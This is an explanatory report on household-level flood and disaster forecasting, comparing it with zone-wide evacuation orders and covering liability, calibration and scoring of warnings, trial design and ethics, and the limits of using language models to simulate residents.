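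The household forecast is useful here because it identifies who should leave first. The danger comes from weighing each household's risk against its own costs while ignoring the delay its car causes for everyone behind it. A bank run is similar, since each customer may be sensible to withdraw money but the bank fails if they all do. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) uses bank runs as an example of harm caused by people's reactions to a forecast. The remedy is for one authority to decide who leaves when, taking the road's capacity into account.

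### The case for one instruction per zone

Giving everyone in a zone the same instruction solves several of these problems. Neighbours who check with one another find that their messages agree. Police can clear a street without knowing anyone's medical history, and they know which houses should be empty. Officials can stagger departures by zone. People without a phone can follow their neighbours, and those without a car are more likely to find a lift if the whole street is leaving.

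A zone order also protects people missing from the data. A household service may tell a family in an unrecorded basement flat to stay because its records place them on the first floor, but an order for the whole street would cover them. Since flood models often differ on which houses are in danger, some of the apparent waste in a zone order is a safety margin. A zone order is also public, so journalists and residents can see who received it and when, and can challenge it if one neighbourhood waits longer than another, which is hard to do with 1,000 private messages.

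When a whole district is ordered out, many people leave unnecessarily. If leaving costs 20 instead of 2, evacuating the whole district costs four times as much as evacuating only the riverside households and accepting some losses higher up. A shared instruction can also fail everyone in a zone at once, as the late orders for western Altadena did. For some people, such as nursing home residents, the journey may be dangerous.

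The case for zone-wide advice is strongest for evacuation, when people share a road and have little time. It is much weaker for hiring a flood barrier or carrying furniture upstairs, which hardly affect the neighbours. A sensible compromise is to give everyone in a zone the same instruction about whether to leave and by when, and let household advice add to it. For example, a man who uses an oxygen machine could be advised to leave two hours earlier and take his spare cylinder, but a household shouldn't be told to ignore an evacuation order because its floor is high. People who can't leave safely need an exception agreed in advance with somebody who knows their circumstances.

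### Who answers for a wrong "you are safe"?

Suppose a service tells the 900 households on higher ground that they don't need to act. Even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, about 30 will flood, and each will have a dated, personally addressed message advising them to do nothing. With a regional forecast of 10%, those families would have no such message, and responsibility would be shared by the forecasters who estimated the risk, the officials who decided whether to warn, and the families who judged what 10% meant for them.

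Rostami-Tabar and colleagues interviewed 21 people who work on forecasting in universities, business, health care, government and aid. They sorted the harms into four groups: injury, loss of services or money, violations of rights, and damage to society and democracy. Interviewees described harm from accurate forecasts as well as wrong ones. One said that data on people's movements, usually collected with good intentions, had helped others to persecute or abduct those people. The study covers forecasting in general, but several of its examples concern disasters. One interviewee warned of the lives at stake "if a forecast says we're safe and an earthquake occurs". The interviews can't establish how common these harms are.

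The researchers suggest that forecasting may have escaped scrutiny partly because it usually concerns groups. When harm is spread thinly, no single person has much reason to complain. Each error in household advice has an identifiable victim, who can more easily seek redress. But this also gives an agency a reason to protect itself by telling everyone to leave, which would defeat the purpose of the detailed forecast.

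A fair liability rule would distinguish bad luck from carelessness. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues write that forecasters may be liable if they were negligent with their data or model, but not if they took all reasonable precautions. They cite the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, after which a court convicted scientists who had advised on the risk. One interviewee recalled that forecasters were jailed for failing to forecast the earthquake, but appeal courts overturned most of the convictions. By the same standard, a family on higher ground that floods despite a carefully made forecast of a 3.3% chance has been unlucky, but it would have a much stronger case if the service had used the floor height of the wrong house.

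Proving this could be difficult, because the weather forecast, the flood model, the building data and the app may come from four different organisations. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues recommend publishing a "model card" with each forecasting model, describing its data, assumptions and uncertainty and naming a person or organisation accountable for it. A household service would also need to keep the data behind each message so that an investigator could find the mistake.

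Disclaimers are easier to provide than other forms of protection, but they protect the agency rather than the household. Victoria's guidance emphasises that nobody can guarantee to evacuate the people on its registers. Australian Emergency Law's *The Victorian Vulnerable People in Emergencies Policy* (2013), a legal commentary, questions how a council could be liable for somebody who had refused to be listed, and notes that listing doesn't guarantee help either. These disclaimers are accurate, since fire crews can't promise to reach everyone. But the people the register is meant for can't respond to a warning and have nobody to help them, so they are the least able to make other arrangements.

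Better wording can prevent some of the harm. A message that tells a household on higher ground "you are safe" could instead give the chance of flooding as about 3 in 100, name the blocked drain that might cause it, and tell the family to follow any evacuation order for their zone.

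## How should an advisory be tested before people depend on it?

A message that puts a household's chance of flooding at 3 in 100 and tells it to follow any evacuation order can fail in several ways. The real chance may be 10 in 100. The household may read the message as an all-clear, receive it after the road has flooded, or understand it but have no car to leave in. No single test would find all these problems, so it makes sense to run several, starting with those that put nobody at risk.

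| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Whether the forecasts would have been right | What people would have done |
| Calibration for each subgroup | Whether the stated risks are right for, say, basement flats | Errors for groups that nobody recorded |
| Comprehension test | Whether people at risk know what the message tells them to do | Whether they would do it |
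| Drill | Whether they can do it, and how long it takes | How they would behave in a real flood at night |
| Live running without public release | Whether data, forecasts and messages are ready in time | Whether anyone would act on them |
| Randomised rollout | Whether the advisory changes what people do and suffer | Effects on rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

### What counts as useful

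An advisory is useful if it helps households make better decisions than the warning they would otherwise get, at an acceptable cost. In the invented district, advising the 100 riverside households to take the precaution that costs 20 saves a net 5,000 per storm if they all do it, and 2,500 if only half do. If half do it and 90 households on higher ground also take the precaution, those 90 spend 1,800 to prevent three losses worth 300 in total, and the net saving drops to 1,000. A service that cost 2,000 per storm to run would then lose 1,000 per storm, even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

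Evaluators therefore need to record six outcomes:

- Receipt in time: whether the message arrived early enough for the action it recommends.
- Understanding: whether people can say what may happen, what to do and by when.
- Action: what they did, confirmed by observation where possible.
- Harm avoided: the difference in injuries, illness, deaths and losses from similar households without the advisory.
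- Needless action: time and money spent by households whose risk, as known beforehand, didn't justify it.
- Differences between groups: all of the above for older people, disabled people, people who speak another language and others whom an average could hide.

Agencies have long judged warnings by how quickly and widely they send them. Lim describes a shift among researchers towards judging them by whether people take the recommended action in time. Evaluators can still easily overlook needless action if they survey only flooded households, because this leaves out people who acted but were not flooded.

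### Replaying past events

In a replay, evaluators give the system only the data that forecasters had at the time and compare its warnings with what happened. A replay that uses measured rain instead of forecast rain tests the flood model but not the advisory. The test should also cover events and places that the modellers didn't use to build the system, since a model can reproduce which streets flooded in the past without capturing the causes.

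Evaluators can only score warnings that have a precise meaning. Many weather services choose a warning level with a risk matrix, a grid that combines an event's potential severity with its likelihood. If the matrix describes impacts only in words, two forecasters who agree on the risk can issue different warnings. According to Taggart and Wilke, the UK Met Office reviews its impact-based warnings subjectively but does not verify them objectively, and a recent attempt at more objective checks ran into difficulties.

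To use Taggart and Wilke's 2025 scoring functions, a service must first fix its thresholds. In their example, a river threatens a town at three heights. At 3 metres it floods a causeway, and residents consider a missed warning about as bad as a false alarm. At 4 metres the primary school has to close, and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. At 6 metres the river breaches a levee and cuts off a third of the town, and a miss is four times as bad. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the service should warn when the probability reaches 1/(1 + k), which is a form of the cost-loss rule. This gives 50%, 25% and 20% for the three heights.

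If the threshold for warning is a probability of p, a false alarm gets a penalty of p and a miss gets 1 − p. Suppose the threshold is 20% and a forecaster believes the river has a probability q of passing 6 metres. Her expected penalty is 0.2 × (1 − q) if she warns and 0.8 × q if she doesn't. The two are equal when q is 20%, and warning has the lower expected penalty when q is higher, so she gets the best expected score by following the rule. Each penalty is then multiplied by a weight for how much the decision matters to the town, in this case 1, 3 and 10.

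Suppose two services issue warnings for the same 20 storms. Service A warns readily and Service B sparingly. The penalties below include the weights.

| River height | False alarm | Miss | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 false alarms | 1 miss |
| 4 m | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 false alarms | 1 miss |
| 6 m | 2 | 8 | 2 false alarms | 1 miss |
| Total penalty | | | 8.25 | 10.75 |

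Service A wins, despite making nine errors to Service B's three. With equal weights, the totals would be 3.15 and 2.05, and Service B would win. Evaluators should therefore agree on the weights with residents before seeing any results. Twenty storms may also be too few, since a single missed flood accounts for 8 of Service B's 10.75 points.

Taggart and Wilke checked their scores on a million simulated days with six imaginary forecasters. The forecaster with the best information who followed the rules ranked first. Two others had the same information but warned too readily or too reluctantly. They did worse, but still beat a forecaster who followed the rules with poorer information.

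They also replayed forecasts of the rain that Tropical Cyclone Jasper brought to Queensland, Australia, on 17 December 2023, using measurements from 177 gauges. Warnings based on an ensemble of 51 forecasts generally scored best. On the final morning, warnings based on a single high-resolution forecast scored worse than never warning at all under all but one set of weights. That forecast predicted 57 millimetres of rain for Cairns, which received 370. Six of the 51 ensemble members predicted more than 415. This test covers only one day's rain, but it supports giving probabilities instead of a single detailed prediction.

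A household service could use the same method with each home's floor height as a threshold.

An average score can hide a group for which the advice is poor, so evaluators should also check calibration for each group, as multicalibration requires. This is difficult for small groups. If a service gives 50 basement flats a 10% risk and five of them flood, the forecast looks perfect, but the true risk could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The range is wider if all five flooded in the same storm. When evaluators check many groups, about one in 20 will fail a standard statistical test by chance even if the forecasts are right. If a group fails, evaluators should look more closely, using data from other storms.

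### Readers, rehearsals and silent running

Forecasts of Cyclones Idai and Kenneth in 2019 were accurate, but many people in Mozambique were still unsure how strong the storms would be or how to protect themselves, according to a report from the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2022). A comprehension test can find this problem before a storm arrives. Researchers show the message to people who live in the area at risk, including some who read poorly or speak another language, and ask them to explain it in their own words. Thirty people are enough to find common misunderstandings, but even if none of them misreads the message, up to about 10% of residents could still misread it.

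People may also like an advisory without following it. Researchers tested Ethos, a heat warning system fitted to individual homes, with 78 people aged 65 or over in south-east Queensland. *A digital heat early warning system for older adults* reports that participants found the system easy to use and were better prepared for heat after a summer with it. But their use of cheap cooling measures, such as fans and hand baths, did not increase significantly. The study was designed to test the system's usability, and the system's effectiveness still needs a proper trial.

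A drill tests whether people can carry out the advice. It could show that the wheelchair taxi takes 50 minutes to arrive, or that the evacuation centre is locked. In one flood programme in Golestan Province, Iran, village teams mapped the areas at risk, helped families to make plans and ran evacuation exercises over three months. Bradley, McFarland and Clarke (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication*, report that the odds of having taken steps such as storing emergency supplies or holding a drill were 6 to 50 times as high with the programme. Part of this increase reflects drills that the programme itself organised. The researchers didn't assign areas to the programme at random, and nobody measured whether more people escaped a flood.

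The next step is to run the whole system during real storms without sending its messages to the public. The system records each message and the time it was produced, and evaluators later compare it with what happened and with the official warning. This can reveal faults that a replay misses, such as late river data or the kind of software failure that sent an evacuation warning to all of Los Angeles County. The main difficulty is waiting for enough severe events. If each district averages one severe storm every ten years, evaluators need 100 districts to see about 20 storms in two years. They also need a rule for what to do if the system predicts a danger that officials have missed. The obvious rule is to phone the duty forecaster at once, even though doing so spoils the comparison with the official warning.

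### How strong are the trials so far?

Few advisories have gone through the last step, a randomised trial. Bradley and colleagues searched for studies of disaster communication since 2000 and found 27 that qualified. Only two were randomised, and neither tested a warning of an approaching hazard. One compared group discussions with written information for 231 Latino residents of Los Angeles County, and relied on the residents' own reports of how prepared they were. The other tested a computer game about earthquakes on 250 university students.

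A later review has similar problems. In *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness*, Amberson, Heagele and colleagues (2024) found 17 studies of programmes that helped households to prepare. The combined estimate was a 6.12-fold increase in the odds of having emergency supplies, but the plausible range ran from 0.13 to 284, too wide to show whether the programmes helped, hurt or did nothing. Amberson and colleagues also found a small improvement in what people did to prepare, but rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. No study reported any adverse effects, but this is weak evidence of safety if few researchers looked for them.

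Heat warnings have been tested somewhat better. *Community Trial on Heat Related-Illness Prevention Behaviors and Knowledge for the Elderly* describes a study in Nagasaki, Japan, of warnings broadcast into every home. Compared with people who received nothing, those who heard the warnings improved only in their use of hats or parasols. People who also received bottled water with advice on the label drank more, cooled themselves more and used air conditioning more at night. But about 30% of the 1,524 people selected didn't complete both questionnaires, and the others reported their own behavior.

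When a warning goes out by private phone call, researchers can choose at random which individuals receive it. Mehiriz, Gosselin and colleagues (2018) did this for Longueuil's heat warnings in *The Effect of an Automated Phone Warning and Health Advisory System*. Loudspeakers and sirens reach everyone nearby, so trials of them have to randomly assign whole villages or zones.

### How many households does a trial need?

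Suppose 2% of households in flooded villages normally have somebody injured, and researchers want to know whether an advisory cuts this to 1%. The number of households they need in each arm, meaning each group that the trial compares, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.01. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of mistaking chance for an effect, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The answer is about 2,300.

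Households in the same village resemble one another, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 scattered across the country. If researchers sample m households per village and the correlation within villages is ρ, they need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many households as they would if the households were scattered. With 20 households per village and a correlation of 0.05, they need 1.95 times as many.

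| Situation | Households per arm | Villages per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Households assigned individually | 2,300 | – |
| 20 households per village | 4,500 | 226 |
| Only a fifth of villages flood | 22,500 | 1,130 |
| Only 79% of households can be surveyed | 28,500 | 1,130 |

IDinsight managed to survey 79% of its intended sample in Bihar, where teams had to cross rivers by boat. A larger sample would make up for the missing interviews, but the results would still be biased if the worst-hit families were the ones who had moved away.

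For the Bihar trial, Jagnani and Pande planned to survey 5,000 households in 319 panchayats. They left the registry's field for the smallest detectable effect blank. On the assumptions above, the trial could reliably detect a fall in injuries from 2% to about 0.8% if every panchayat flooded. If only a fifth flooded, it could easily miss even a complete end to injuries. The trial is much better suited to measuring common outcomes, such as whether people received an alert.

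The correlation within villages can also be far higher than 0.05. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.65 in a trial that promoted vaccination in rural Ghana. At that level, the injury trial would need about 31,000 households per arm instead of 4,500, before allowing for villages that stay dry. Spreading the same number of people over more villages makes the estimate more precise. When Batistoni and colleagues simulated this with 134 villages instead of 45, the standard error of the estimated effect fell by 31% to 41%. Adding villages is harder in a flood trial if each one needs its own volunteers.

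Making protective action the main outcome is more practical. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of households that act requires only about 750 households per arm, with 20 per village and the original correlation of 0.05. Researchers can still record injuries in the same way in every trial and pool the results later.

Tests of whether warnings prevent deaths usually have to rely on national records. N and Lee cite an estimate that France's heat warning system saved 4,400 lives in the 2006 heatwave. But France introduced the system after the deadly heatwave of 2003, when families, doctors and care homes also learned to take heat seriously. The estimate can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of those other changes.

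### A trial of granularity alone

No trial has yet shown whether a finer forecast leads to better decisions when everything else stays the same. To find out, researchers could randomly assign villages or urban zones to three versions of an advisory that differ only in whether the probability of water entering the home comes from a forecast for the district, the village or the household. Each household would get a message addressed to it by name, through the same phone call and volunteers and with the same lead time. The message would give the probability and advise whether to take a particular precaution.

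In the invented district, the regional version would tell every household that a precaution costing a fifth of the loss it prevents is unnecessary. The household version would tell the riverside families to take the precaution and the other families that they don't need to. Every version uses the household's name, so this design separates the effect of better information from the effect of personal wording, which wasn't possible with the Australian bushfire emails.

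Only the 100 riverside households get different advice in the two versions, so researchers should deliberately interview many of them. If the share taking the precaution rises from 20% to 40%, about 150 riverside households per arm would be enough to detect the change. A random sample of the whole district would have to be ten times as large to include that many. Researchers should also interview families higher up, to check that they don't ignore an evacuation order because they were given a figure of 3.3%.

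The best main outcome would be the difference in action between high-risk and low-risk households. To measure it, the researchers need to calculate the household forecast in all three arms, even where they don't send it. They should also count the total cost of precautions and flood losses, since a finer forecast with large errors could increase the difference in action and still leave people worse off.

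It would also help to give households in half of the villages in each arm enough money for the precaution. If the finer forecast helps only in those villages, lack of money is the main obstacle. If it helps in neither half, there is little reason to pay for household forecasts there.

### Is it fair to withhold a warning?

The obvious objection to this trial is that researchers would tell a riverside family it has a 10% chance of flooding when their forecast is 70%. Giving a control group no warning at all would be worse, and is rarely necessary. The Bihar trial, for instance, kept Google's phone alerts on in both groups.

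Researchers usually justify a control group by equipoise, meaning that nobody knows which arm will do better. Equipoise is plausible for household forecasts at first, since flood models often disagree about individual houses and people may misread probabilities. It becomes much less plausible once the silent run has shown that about 70% of such houses flood. A family would want that figure even if nobody had proved that it leads to better decisions.

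A reasonable compromise is to vary only the advice about protecting property. Every household whose members could be in danger would get the same urgent warning in all three arms, and every village would get the most detailed forecast when the trial ended. An independent committee could end the trial early if one version proved clearly better. These protections are worth having even though they would make the trial less informative about saving lives.

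An agency can also introduce the advisory in stages, in random order. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* argues that this raises little ethical difficulty if every place will get the programme and they can't all get it at once. The argument is weaker if the agency delays a service it could provide everywhere immediately. A flood may also hit a village before it gets the advisory. Researchers should compare villages with and without the advisory in the same season, because one year's floods can be far worse than the next.

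Medical researchers have faced the same problem in emergencies. In *Cluster Randomized Trials*, a chapter of World Health Organization guidance, Coldiron and Grais describe a vaccine trial during the West African Ebola outbreak. Contacts of patients got the vaccine either immediately or 21 days later. The design was controversial, but many accepted it as a compromise between rigour and giving people the hoped-for protection.

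Researchers in Niger could start a meningitis trial quickly because they had written the protocol and obtained ethical approval before the epidemic. They then enrolled 49 villages, with 71,308 residents, in 27 days. In each village, they gave antibiotics to everyone, only to patients' households, or to no one. Treating everyone cut the rate of disease by 60%, while treating households had no effect. Flood researchers could prepare in the same way before the rainy season.

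The researchers could not have collected written consent from 71,308 people in a month, so village chiefs gave permission for their villages to take part, health workers explained the trial, and residents could refuse the antibiotics. The researchers followed *The Ottawa Statement* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012), the main international guidance on trials that assign whole communities to study groups. A chief's permission doesn't replace a resident's consent, and an ethics committee has to approve any exception to individual consent. An exception is harder to justify for a household advisory that stores medical details, because somebody has to ask residents for those details anyway and can ask for consent at the same time.

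The guidance has gaps that are likely to matter for disaster trials. *Ethical issues in cluster randomized trials conducted in low- and middle-income countries* reports that the guidance's developers acknowledge people from those countries were underrepresented. *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* points out that the guidance doesn't specifically cover introducing a programme in stages.

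### Can language models play the residents?

Because these trials are so large and ethically awkward, a language model could be used to simulate residents' responses instead. Some evidence suggests this could work. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with 469 real effects, including effects published after its training data ended. But it systematically overestimated the size of the effects, and it did less well on a second set of 15 very large studies.

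Survey answers are also easier to predict than behaviour. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The simulated answers were about as accurate as a simple regression's, but the models' errors in estimating the effects of the 11 messages were about twice as large as the regression's, and were worst for behaviour. In the human data, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action (0.11). In one model's simulations, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model was prompted to reason from values and beliefs. A simulation with this fault would undercount people who believe a flood warning but stay at home.

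Batistoni and colleagues compared simulated participants with those in two real vaccination trials, in Ghana and Sweden. In Sweden, a payment raised the vaccination rate by 4.7 percentage points. The estimates from four models trained on related studies were 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. When the researchers instead trained the models on a fifth of the real participants, the simulated vaccination rates became realistic, but the models had mostly copied that sample, including its chance errors. Their estimates of the effects were no better than assuming that no intervention had any effect. Where the models predicted which individuals would get vaccinated, a regression on four survey questions did so about equally well.

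High overall accuracy can be misleading when predicting who will evacuate. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to predict who had left during real wildfires, based on surveys taken afterwards. GPT-4o alone was right for 74% of people but identified only 31% of those who stayed. Versions guided by a theory of how people respond to danger were right for 79% to 90%, depending on the language model. One version, trained on a Colorado fire and tested on a Californian one, was right for 77% of people, below the 80% achievable by predicting that everybody left. But it identified 87% of those who stayed, which is more useful to a rescue team. The models predicted decisions made under the warnings people actually received, so the results provide no evidence on how a different message would have changed those decisions.

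These experiments used models much weaker than those available in late 2026, and newer models may predict behaviour better. Researchers could find out only by comparing the newer models' predictions with the results of real trials of warnings, and there are few such trials.

Simulated residents can still help an agency decide what to test. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends using them only for rough estimates, for example to choose which versions of a message to test in a trial. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a system in which simulated students read university announcements and a separate check flags the ones they misinterpret. An agency could do the same with a flood message before its comprehension test. If a simulated resident takes "move to higher ground" to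 mean driving across the valley, the agency can fix the wording without knowing how many people would make that mistake. The agency still has to show the message to people who live by the river, even if no simulated resident misreads it.
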